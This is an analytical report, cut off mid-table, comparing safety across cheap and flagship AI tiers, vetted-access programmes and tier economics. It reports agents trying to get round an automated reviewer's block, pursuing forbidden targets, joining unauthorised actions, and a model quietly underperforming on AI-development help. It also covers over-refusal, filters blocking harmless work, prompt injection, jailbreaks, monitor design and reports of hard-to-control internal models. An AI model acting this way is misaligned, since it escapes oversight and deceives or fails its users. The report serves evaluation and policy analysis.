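Manipulation can come from the user, as in a jailbreak, or from material the model reads while working, which is called prompt injection. For example, an email or web page might contain instructions meant to make an agent act against its user. In July OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 models against known injections. When the instructions arrived through connected apps, all three models resisted at least 99.9% of the time. When they appeared in search results and other tool output, Terra, the mid-priced model, resisted 94.6%, compared with 91.0% for Sol and 89.7%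 for Luna, so price is a poor guide to this risk.

The September jailbreak results show a much larger difference between tiers. OpenAI tested the GPT-6 models on a fixed set of hostile prompts and measured how often each refused to give unsafe help:

| Subject | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
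| Violence, moderate | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Luna complied with about a quarter of the high-risk biology prompts, and Astra with fewer than 3%. OpenAI's 95% confidence intervals for the share of prompts each model did not comply with are 69.1–77.9% for Luna and 95.6–98.7% for Astra, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. On severe violence, by contrast, the intervals for Sol and Luna overlap almost completely.

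The same models' safety rates were much closer when nobody was attacking them. Astra and Sol answered severe biological requests safely 99.8% of the time, and Luna did so 98.5% of the time. A buyer who saw only those figures would not know that Luna was much easier to manipulate.

OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones, so its lead over Sol on cybersecurity is less impressive than it looks. The figures also exclude the effect of the filters used with each model in deployment. The table has no column for GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, but attackers had designed those prompts to defeat earlier models, so the result is little evidence of how it handles ordinary traffic and shows nothing definite about GPT-5.6 Luna.

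A fixed set of prompts goes out of date as attackers learn new methods. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found new ways past GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing before launch and expected to find more. A good test plan therefore keeps some prompts secret and adds new ones each time. Specialists should run this part of the testing and send any successful attack to the provider before publishing results.

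### Conduct as an agent

Smaller models seem to cause more accidents. In July, OpenAI gave agents difficult tasks in workspaces where the user had made changes, and scored them on whether they left those changes alone. Sol scored 0.83, Terra 0.81 and Luna 0.73. When the agent also had to complete the task correctly, the scores fell to 0.44, 0.37 and 0.32.

Deliberately ignoring a limit is a different fault, and the stronger model did it more often. In one of the tests that OpenAI reported in September, an automated reviewer blocked an action by the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 7.3% of runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 4.3%. Another test added a tempting target to very hard security exercises, and the models were supposed to leave it alone. Sol went after it in 59.6% of cases, Luna in 19.7%, and the GPT-6 models in none.

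These results are consistent, because avoiding an accidental overwrite and finding a way round a restriction both take skill. A cheap agent is more likely to damage a customer's files by mistake, while a flagship is more likely to find a loophole if its training hasn't taught it to respect the limit. A company choosing an agent should therefore weigh the two kinds of failure by what the agent can access. Accidents may matter most for an agent that edits shared documents, while for one that holds passwords, the bigger worry is probably that it will exceed its permissions.

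A model can also have a low rate of misconduct because it doesn't get far enough to misbehave. In a third test, agents could come across a message board where other apparent agents encouraged them to take unauthorised actions. GPT-6 Luna never joined in, but it found the board in only 76% of runs, compared with at least 96% for the others. OpenAI correctly calculates the misconduct rate using only the runs in which the model found the board. GPT-6 Sol took a forbidden action in 11% of those runs, and Astra in none.

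### The filters around Luna

OpenAI treats Sol, Terra and Luna as "High" capability in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, this means a model could give a novice meaningful help with a known severe threat. Luna, the model on the free plan, has the same rating as Sol, the flagship, but is weaker at attacking computers. In August, Luna succeeded in 61.5% of simulated network scenarios, compared with 83.3% for Sol, which attempted one fewer scenario.

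All three GPT-5.6 models have a two-stage monitor for biology and cybersecurity. A fast classifier flags conversations about either subject, and a separate safety model then checks what was flagged and can block the answer. Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to stop it.

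Luna doesn't have activation classifiers. According to the July card, it uses an updated version of the classifier OpenAI used with GPT-5.5, followed by the same safety model. OpenAI kept each model's existing arrangement when it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, so free users don't get activation classifiers whichever version of Luna they use.

Lighter filters might be reasonable for a weaker model, and OpenAI says it tailors its safeguards to what each model can do. That argument is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. In August, Luna scored slightly higher than Sol on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats, once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI reports that its monitoring caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases in a difficult test set, but it gives no separate figures for Luna. A regulator or large buyer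 should ask for those figures to find out whether the missing layer matters.

### What independent tests add

Provider cards use private prompts and graders, so an outside test that asks every model the same questions is a valuable check. Deniz and colleagues offer the broadest one, but their published top 20 contains only one entry each for Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, so it can't show how Anthropic's Haiku compares with Sonnet or Opus, or how Google's smaller Flash models compare with Pro. OpenAI's results shouldn't stand in for those comparisons, since each company trains and filters its models differently. A buyer of Claude or Gemini needs to fill in the four measures separately, using its own tests and the cards for the exact versions on offer.

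The top 20 does include several sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 model, which had the same kind of safety training:

| Test (higher is better) | 122 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Safety alignment | 85.4 | 86.6 |
| Jailbreak resistance | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| Avoiding unnecessary refusals | 79.0 | 78.7 |
| Factual accuracy and consistency | 73.1 | 70.5 |
| Handling deliberately confusing wording | 69.2 | 66.1 |

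As with Sol and Luna, the smaller model did about as well as the larger one on compliance but was slightly less reliable. Unlike GPT-6 Luna, it also resisted jailbreaks about as well as the larger model, though these were published tests that a developer could have trained against. The evidence so far suggests that a provider can bring a small model's compliance close to a large one's if it tries. There is much less reason to expect equal reliability, and resistance to new attacks has to be measured each time.

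### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

OpenAI often says a model performs comparably to another when it finds no statistically significant difference between them. The August compliance tests compared Luna with GPT-5.5 Instant, so "comparably" there doesn't mean comparably to Sol. Even a direct comparison with Sol could easily miss a large difference if the test were small.

Suppose a tester gives 200 prompts to each of two models. The flagship complies with the rules on 192 (96%) and the cheaper model on 184 (92%). The cheaper model fails twice as often, but the difference is not significant at the 5% level on the usual test. The 95% confidence interval for the cheaper model's compliance rate relative to the flagship's runs from 8.6 points lower to 0.6 points higher, so the cheaper model might be as safe or might be much worse.

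Some of OpenAI's categories appear to be smaller than that. Its tables don't give the number of prompts, but all 13 extremism scores in the July and August cards match a whole number of passes out of 53. If there were 53 prompts, Luna's August lead of 92.5% to 90.6% comes from a single answer. The July gore scores all fit a set of 65 prompts, which would make Luna's 12-point deficit a difference of eight answers, too few to rule out chance.

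So the same table can exaggerate one difference and hide another. The remedy is a non-inferiority test, in which the provider starts by assuming that the cheaper model is worse by an unacceptable amount and must produce enough evidence to reject that, instead of assuming that the models are equal and looking for evidence that they differ, as in an ordinary test.

### Working out how many prompts a test needs

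The tester first fixes a margin m, the largest loss that would be acceptable. If both models really comply at rate p, the number of prompts each one needs is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / m².

The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of passing a model that is worse by the full margin. The 0.842 gives a model that is as good as the flagship an 80% chance of passing. At 96% compliance and a margin of 2 points, 2p(1 − p) is 0.0768 and m² is 0.0004, so the test needs about 1,190 prompts per model. Halving the margin quadruples that number.

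| Compliance of both models | Largest loss to rule out | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2 points | 1,190 |
| 96% | 1 point | 4,750 |
| 90% | 2 points | 2,780 |
| 99.8% | 0.2 points | 6,170 |

With 53 prompts, the same formula gives a margin of between 9 and 10 points.

After the test, the tester calculates the upper limit, which is the largest loss consistent with the results. It equals the observed loss plus 1.645 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n], where p₁ and p₂ are the two observed rates. If the flagship breaks the rules on 48 of 1,190 prompts and the cheaper model on 55, the observed loss is 0.59 points and the upper limit is 1.96 points, so the cheaper model passes. If the cheaper model broke the rules on 60 prompts, the upper limit would be 2.41 points and it wouldn't pass, even though an ordinary test would find no significant difference.

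The tester has to set the margin before seeing any results, based on how much additional harm is acceptable. At 96% compliance, a 2-point margin allows 50% more failures. At 99.8%, the same margin would allow failures to rise elevenfold, which few people would accept for help with biological weapons. GPT-6 Luna scored 1.3 points below Astra on severe biological requests, which means it gave about seven times as many unsafe answers. For rare and serious failures, the margin should be a small multiple of the flagship's failure rate.

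Several details change the number of prompts:

- If the cheaper model is truly 1 point worse, showing that the loss is below 2 points takes about 5,300 prompts. A provider that expects a small loss has to plan for it.
- Giving both models the same prompts can save money. The tester then replaces 2p(1 − p) with the share of prompts on which one model passes and the other fails. If that share is 4%, about 620 prompts are enough for a 2-point margin.
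- Asking 100 prompts twelve times each isn't the same as asking 1,200 different ones, since a model tends to treat the same prompt the same way. Rewordings of one prompt have a similar problem.
- Requiring a pass in eight separate subjects is much harder than it sounds. A truly equal model with an 80% chance in each would pass all eight only 17% of the time, if the results were independent. Restoring the overall chance to 80% takes about 2,440 prompts per subject.

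Testing eight subjects takes almost 20,000 prompts per model, which a provider can afford because it can grade most answers automatically. A small buyer could focus on the two or three subjects that matter most in its work and accept a wider margin for the others.

Poor testing makes non-inferiority easier to show, so whoever wants the cheaper model to pass has little reason to test carefully. If the grader misses 30% of unsafe answers from both models, a real safety gap of 4 points will be measured as 2.8. Easy prompts also shrink the measured gap, because both models will answer nearly all of them safely. One protection is to have people regrade a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer. Another is to include a third model known to be less safe. If the test can't distinguish that model from the flagship, it isn't sensitive enough to show that the cheaper model is as safe.

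### When the test measures the wrong model

A provider may send a request to a model other than the one the tester chose. In 2025, ChatGPT used a router that picked a GPT-5 model for each question, and a mini version took over after a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI also continued to train the router on signals such as users' preferences. Someone testing "GPT-5" in ChatGPT was therefore testing a mix of models that could change from week to week.

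Current plans can still switch models at a usage limit, and safety tests use enough prompts to reach one. For example, a tester could send 1,190 prompts through a paid plan and have a weaker model take over after the first 600. If the flagship complies 96% of the time and the replacement 92%, the combined score will be 94%. A cheaper model that also scored 94% would appear equal to the flagship, although it is 2 points worse.

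Switching models for safety reasons distorts the results more because it depends on the prompt. Fable 5.2's filters divert flagged questions to older models, so a test using dangerous cybersecurity prompts could end up measuring mostly Opus 4.8. That is a fair test of what subscribers receive, but it provides little evidence of how Fable itself responds to requests the filters fail to flag.

The tester should record which model answered each prompt, wherever the provider reveals it, and report one result for all the answers the plan returned and another for only those from the named model. If the provider won't disclose the model, the tester can make claims only about the plan. To keep usage limits from distorting the results, the tester can spread the work over several days or ask the provider for accounts with ordinary settings and a higher allowance.

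Some products use several models by design. ChatGPT's voice models, for example, hand harder tasks to other models, and OpenAI tested them with that handover switched on to match how people would use them. This suits a finished product better than testing the voice model alone.

### Effort settings, untested models and old results

A reasoning model's answers depend on how long it thinks. In August OpenAI ran its tests of dangerous capability at the highest effort available and its safety tests at the lowest, since most people use ChatGPT that way. Those are sensible choices, but the safety scores don't cover the answers a free user gets after pressing the Think button or a Plus user gets after moving the slider up.

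The same name can also refer to different versions. On HealthBench Professional, the July version of Luna, the cheap model, scored 55.7, higher than both the August version of Luna (44.1) and the August version of Sol (54.0). The July versions ran in Work and Codex and the August ones in Chat, and the effort settings probably differed too. Mixing scores from the two cards could therefore mislead a tester about how the tiers compare. The tester should compare both models at equal effort to isolate the effect of the model, then at each plan's default to measure what users get.

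Providers also leave cheaper models out of some tests altogether:

- In July OpenAI replayed real conversations to forecast how often a new model would break its rules in ordinary use, but only with Sol.
- The August card describes both models as on a par with their predecessors on prompt injection, yet its table has no column for Luna.
- In September OpenAI left GPT-6 Luna out of tests of whether a model can control its written reasoning, which matters for monitoring.

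Testing only the stronger model is sometimes reasonable, because if it can't do something dangerous, a weaker one from the same family probably can't either. OpenAI skipped its most demanding biology tests for GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier ones. But this reasoning doesn't apply to behaviour. As the jailbreak table shows, a free user can't infer Luna's resistance to manipulation from GPT-6 Astra's.

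A passing result also applies only to the version tested. Deniz and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o overall but almost 22 points lower on privacy, so a newer model can be worse on something a buyer cares about. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists October updates for both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, only weeks after the September results. A large buyer should ask for a contract term requiring notice of such changes, run a smaller set of prompts after each one, and repeat the full test if the results get worse.

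## Restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users

Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names. Anyone who pays can use Fable 5.2, but filters send many cybersecurity and biology requests to weaker models. Mythos 5.2 has looser filters and is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Because both cost the same and nobody can move from Fable to Mythos by paying more, the split isn't price discrimination, although it may help Anthropic's business in other ways.

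The arrangement grew out of Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to selected companies so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* names Apple and Nvidia among the partners. In June, Anthropic decided its filters were good enough for a general release. It launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for the existing partners, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

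### Deciding what to hold back

Anthropic looks for uplift, meaning help with serious harm that a malicious person couldn't get from other sources, such as a search engine. In the system card for the June models, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes.

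Anthropic judged that the model could help with known biological weapons but not new ones, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In one test, Mythos-class models with no training for the task beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so a filter that blocks the subject also blocks the medical research.

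Capabilities that a provider holds back in its flagship soon appear in cheaper models. Anthropic published these scores in November:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5, safeguards off | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding known flaws) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Protein binder design | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Mythos 5.1 was the restricted model released in September. The cheaper Opus 5.5, without its safeguards, beats Mythos 5.1 on all three tests. A restriction on Mythos models alone would have lost most of its purpose that same autumn. Anthropic's verification programme now also covers the newest Opus and Sonnet models.

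### Setting the filter

Fable's filters are separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation. In tests where nobody tried to evade the filters, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. Outsiders paid by Anthropic to attack the filters spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many requests, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale.

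Strict filters also stop harmless work. Anthropic reported in June that Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that some of the requests were harmless. It didn't say how many, but probably nearly all were, because malicious users are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 sessions are malicious and the filter catches 95 of them. The table compares a filter that wrongly flags 4% of harmless sessions with a narrower one that makes 85% fewer such mistakes.

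| | Broad filter | Narrower filter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 3,996 | 599 |
| Share of all sessions flagged | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| Malicious share of flagged sessions | 2.3% | 13.7% |

The average also doesn't show which users are interrupted. If security and biology professionals accounted for 5% of sessions and received all the broad filter's false alarms, the filter would interrupt about four in five of their sessions, while most other customers would never notice it.

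Anthropic later loosened the filters. It updated Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false positives. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, Axios reported that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. But interventions would also fall if the filters missed more dangerous requests. To show that accuracy had improved, Anthropic would have to publish the share of dangerous requests the filters still catch.

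### Choosing the fallback

A provider can refuse a flagged request, pass it to a weaker model or hold the answer for review. Anthropic's apps switch to a weaker model and tell the user when they do. Developers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves.

The fallback model determines how much help an unverified user can get. In June, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because Opus 4.8 was answering them. Fable has since improved but its cybersecurity fallback hasn't changed, so a security engineer whose harmless question gets flagged now loses more capability than in June. Moving to a newer fallback, as Anthropic has done for biology, would help that engineer but also give unverified users some of the ability Anthropic is trying to restrict.

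### Checking applicants

For security professionals whose work keeps triggering the filters, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Individuals and organisations on any paid plan or the API | No default limit | Two days |
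| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations on Enterprise or the API | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations on Enterprise or the API | Up to 25 | None; reviewed with the US government |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require login methods that resist phishing and will no longer allow long-lived keys.

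Red Team applicants have to show that attacking systems is their job. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and provides a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. This route is open to young companies but not to freelancers who mainly do offensive security work.

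Approval covers only work on the applicant's own systems and independent research into flaws. A firm that wants to serve clients needs separate permission for each service. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate Claude, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products in which customers can prompt the model. Otherwise, an approved company could sell access to the restricted model to people who would never pass the checks.

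Verification applies to one subject at a time, so a team approved for cybersecurity still faces the biology filters. Life scientists have a separate programme, and in June Anthropic planned to give a small group of them Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry filters but with its cybersecurity filters still on.

### Monitoring use and withdrawing access

An identity check can't show what an approved user will do later, or whether someone will steal the account. Anthropic therefore keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default on Fable and Mythos, including when customers use them through another company's cloud. The data helps Anthropic find attacks spread over many requests, each of which may look harmless. Anthropic promises to log every time an employee views the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it.

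A thirty-day retention period is a problem for banks and hospitals whose rules forbid suppliers to keep their data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, written for corporate buyers, also warns that safety monitoring is now close to "potential government visibility". Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is generally available, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without data retention.

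Verification rules have changed in the same direction. Under Anthropic's earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, organisations with a zero-retention agreement couldn't join. Those with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can now join for internal work. This widens access, but it also leaves Anthropic with less evidence about some of its most trusted users until the new monitoring is ready.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Applicants it turns down can reapply after seven days. Those who qualify for a lower level than they requested get that level while they wait. The rules provide no appeal to anyone outside the company, which matters for a testing firm that has built its business around the model.

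### Google's head start and OpenAI's layers

Google uses vetting mainly to decide who gets a new model first. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon* that selected cyber defenders would get the model from the week of 28 October, and that access would then widen through Google's Fairwind programme. Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. The defenders' head start lasted about two weeks. Gemini 4 Argon followed a similar path, reaching vetted defenders by 1 October and everyone else by 13 October.

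Fairwind also places a lasting restriction on Google's specialised cybersecurity models, which only some partners can use. The models work with CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws and writes repairs. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) lists the priority groups as governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology. The programme had more than 650 partners at its launch in September.

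According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may give access only to their internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams. They must use phishing-resistant login and track what employees do, and they can't share or sell access. In July, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published no selection criteria for an earlier restricted model. Fairwind's rules improve on that, but Anthropic's are easier to prepare for because they list the documents that count as evidence.

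OpenAI also gives unrestricted access to its cyber models only to vetted security researchers, governments and corporate partners, as Axios reported in June. It requires approval for Daybreak Blue, its cybersecurity offer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes such access as one layer of a larger system. OpenAI pauses suspicious answers and can review a whole account after flagging some of its activity. Account review helps with requests that a defender and an attacker might word identically, since their other conversations probably look quite different.

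OpenAI is wary of relying on restricted access for long. It limited the GPT-5.6 preview to a few partners at the US government's request, but objected that this kept the best tools from cyber defenders as well as ordinary customers.

### Are the restrictions commercial?

Fable 5's filter on AI development, which had little to do with weapons or hacking, is the best evidence of a commercial motive. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that the model at first gave deliberately worse help with building cutting-edge AI, without telling the user. Researchers were furious, and Anthropic quickly changed the policy so that Fable would refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model, and would tell the user either way. The article still objects that a company shouldn't stop customers from using its product to compete with it. Anthropic could argue that faster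 AI development is itself a risk, but the filter also hindered its rivals, as does the one against distillation.

Restriction can also work as advertising. According to the same article, some observers suspect that Anthropic stresses the danger of Mythos to persuade customers that it has the most powerful technology. Approval has marketing value for customers too. Elisity, a network security company, announced that it was the first vendor of its kind to declare its participation in Anthropic's programme. Google gains a sales lead whenever an organisation must become a Cloud customer before applying to Fairwind.

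However, the filters cost Anthropic business. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the filters. A seller using restrictions only to increase revenue would be unlikely to annoy paying customers this way and then sell others the unrestricted version at the same price. The cybersecurity restriction also follows a large measured difference between models, and Anthropic loosened it within months. Even The Batch, which criticised the AI research filter, called the split between Mythos and Fable reasonable while security teams continued their repairs.

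This suggests that risk explains the cybersecurity and biology restrictions fairly well, and that commercial interest explains at least part of the other two. An outsider could test this by checking whether security teams at competing AI companies get verified on the same terms as everyone else. If a provider kept its filter long after a rival had released the same ability without one, that would also suggest commercial interest.

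### Models that stay inside the company

Some models are unavailable even to vetted customers. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). These models were hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed their company could release the strongest ones safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

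OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Anthropic's point is right, because vetting addresses the danger from users rather than from the model. Even if a background check establishes that a penetration tester is honest, the model could still ignore the tester's instructions. If a model is hard to control, its own developer's network may be one of the worst places to run it, because the company keeps its code and its other models there.

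Internal use also creates an unusual tier, in which the developer can use its best model for its own research and products while nobody else can buy it. Outsiders can test the model only if the company invites them. A regulator can ask who applied for access to Mythos and who was refused, but it would have to learn that an internal model exists before it could ask what work the model does and who can stop it.

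### Who gets left out

Small defenders have good reason to complain about these programmes. Attackers look for the weakest target, which may be a town hospital with one IT employee. Fairwind starts with governments, large infrastructure operators and major technology companies. Anthropic is more open, since an open-source maintainer can apply alone. But the free plan doesn't qualify, and subscribers to the $20 plan have to buy extra credits to use Mythos. In-house teams that want Red Team Access have to document a security programme, for example with a formal certificate or a bug bounty that has run for a year. Many capable teams in poorer countries won't have either. A power company outside the United States that wants Specialized Access also has to accept a review involving the US government.

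Supporters of early access reply that repairs reach many more people than the model does. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a clinic in Kenya gets the update without applying for access. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports Google's claim that Argon found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Giving the model to the software's maker first could protect more patients than giving it to every hospital at once, because only the maker can repair the flaw for everyone.

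This argument works for widely used software that someone still maintains, but not for a program written for one ministry or an old machine whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. A repair can also expose people who install it late, since attackers can study the change to find the flaw. The 31-minute Windows exploit shows how little time they may need once a flaw is public. A clinic that updates its computers every three months would be in more danger than before the repair, unless attackers already knew about the flaw.

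The length of the head start also matters. Two weeks may be enough for a large company to search its most important code and write repairs, but not for thousands of organisations to test and install them. A longer head start would give those organisations more time, but would also leave excluded defenders without the tool for longer.

Money and staff can fill some of the gap. Hoodline's *Claude Cash Blitz* (2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to $15 million in usage credits for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Smaller governments can receive up to $100,000 each, so the fund would cover 150 of them at that maximum. Google's charitable arm has put $36 million into 35 US cyber clinics, which give free help to more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and utilities. Both schemes serve US organisations, so they don't address the complaint from poorer countries.

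Under Anthropic's rules for managed services, a verified firm in Nairobi could use Mythos to examine local clinics' systems and send them the results, without the clinics needing accounts. Anthropic would have to accept local forms of evidence to verify the firm, and someone would have to pay it. Even without such firms, early access for the makers of important software is justified, but a provider that relies on this argument should also fund people to install the repairs.

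### Data that would show whether a programme works

Anthropic's June announcement credits Glasswing with helping defenders to secure critical software, but gives no count of the flaws they repaired. A list of partners or a high benchmark score can't fill that gap. A regulator or large buyer could ask for four sets of figures:

- Repairs: the number of serious flaws that partners confirmed and fixed, the time each fix took, and the share of affected computers that had installed it after 30 and 90 days. Separate figures by country would show whether the benefits reach organisations outside the programme.
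- Misuse: confirmed cases among approved users, and the share of staged attacks that the monitoring catches. Without the second figure, a low number of cases could simply mean that the provider isn't finding them.
- Errors by the filter: the share of flagged requests that turn out to be harmless when specialists review a random sample, alongside the share of dangerous requests the filter misses.
- Admission: applications, approvals and waiting times by country, size of organisation and level of access, with the reasons for refusals.

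Partners would have repaired some flaws without access, so the repair figures need a comparison group. Providers already admit people in stages because reviews take time. If 200 similar organisations qualify and the provider can admit only 100 this month, it could choose them by lottery and count the serious flaws each group repairs before the second group joins. The difference would be a fair estimate of how many extra repairs access leads to. The provider could admit organisations that run hospitals or power grids without a lottery if a delay would be too dangerous.

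Providers should keep monitoring approved users even when they have found no misuse. If 650 partners had used a model with no misuse, and the monitoring were perfect, the true rate among similar partners could still be as high as about 0.46% at 95% confidence, or roughly one partner in 220. With a model that can write exploits in half an hour, one such partner may be enough to cause serious damage.

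## Measuring who gains and who loses from tiered access

Most people will never apply for vetted access to a model, so their tier depends on what they can pay. Whether that is fair depends partly on what the provider would offer if it couldn't charge some people more than others. If it abolished its expensive plans, free users might get the flagship model, but they might also be left with a worse free plan or none at all.

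### When price differences raise total welfare

Economists worked out part of the answer in the 1980s, for a seller that charges different groups different prices for the same product. AI providers do this when they sell a plan more cheaply in a poorer country. Richard Schmalensee (1981) and Hal Varian (1985) showed that this kind of price discrimination can raise total welfare only if the seller ends up selling more. Total welfare means what the product is worth to its buyers, in money, minus what it costs to serve them. Varian's result puts limits on the change in welfare, ΔW:

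(p₀ − c) × ΔX ≥ ΔW ≥ Σ (pᵢ − c) × Δxᵢ

Here p₀ is the single price the seller would otherwise charge, c is the constant cost of serving one more subscriber, and ΔX is the change in total subscribers. For each group i, pᵢ is the new price and Δxᵢ is the change in subscribers. If the total doesn't rise, the left-hand side is zero or negative, so welfare can't rise either.

Suppose a worldwide price of $14 a month keeps everyone in a poor country out, and each subscriber costs $2 to serve. A local price of $4 brings in 10 million subscribers there and changes nothing elsewhere. Welfare then rises by between $20 million and $120 million a month. But if the provider also raised its price in rich countries and lost 10 million subscribers, the total number of subscribers would stay the same and welfare would fall, because subscriptions would have moved from people willing to pay at least $14 to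 people willing to pay between $4 and $14.

A regulator concerned with equity could still prefer that outcome. The formula gives every dollar of willingness to pay the same weight, even though a student in a poor country may offer only $4 because she has little money.

The output test also doesn't work for tiers of different quality. In the earlier example of high and low users, moving from one version to two leaves the average quality sold at 6, and everyone still has a version. Yet total benefit after costs rises from 24 to 25.3 per user, because more of the quality goes to the users who value it most. The seller gains 2.7 per user, low users gain nothing, and each high user loses 5.3. An auditor therefore has to estimate the effect on each group and can't rely on a count of subscribers.

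### What pays for the free plan

PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads Consumer AI Use as OpenAI Pushes New Paid Tiers* cites a November 2025 report by The Information that only 5% of ChatGPT's users were on paid tiers. If each of them paid $20 a month and cost nothing to serve, they would bring in $1.05 a month for every free user. At the Enterprise token rates given earlier, that would buy about 350 requests on GPT-6 Luna or three or four on GPT-6 Astra, with 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per request.

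The true figures differ because paying users are expensive to serve and API prices aren't the provider's actual costs. But these errors are probably much smaller than the hundredfold price difference between the two models. Subscriptions can plausibly fund heavy free use of a small model, but almost certainly not of a flagship.

Advertising adds to this budget. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a plan to test ads and said they would help keep ChatGPT available at free and affordable prices. Every 10 cents of monthly ad revenue per user would pay for 33 more of those Luna requests, or a third of one Astra request. The ads take up users' attention, and an American on Go who moves to Plus to avoid them pays another $144 a year.

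Ad revenue is also likely to be uneven, because advertisers generally pay more to reach people who have more to spend. Ads might cover the cost of serving a free user in a rich country but not one in a poor country, whose use would depend on other people's subscriptions. A provider that relied on ads alone would then have the least reason to maintain a good free plan in the countries where few people can afford a paid one.

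An audit of a real set of model tiers can take four steps: compare prices with incomes, find out who uses which tier, measure how the weaker model affects people's results, and test what happens when people with unequal models compete.

### Affordability in the United States and India

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026) puts median household income in 2025 at $87,460, or $7,288 a month. A $20-a-month plan takes 0.27% of that.

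India has no equivalent official figure. Its statistics ministry (MoSPI) began the country's first national survey of household income only in 2026, according to Republic World's *MoSPI Launches India's First-Ever National Household Income Survey*, so the table uses spending instead. MoSPI (2024) found that average monthly spending per person in 2023–24 was Rs 4,122 in rural areas and Rs 6,996 in urban areas. The table multiplies these averages by four to represent a family of four and assumes 90 rupees to the dollar. It uses ChatGPT Go's Indian launch price of Rs 399 a month.

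| | US household | Rural Indian family | Urban Indian family |
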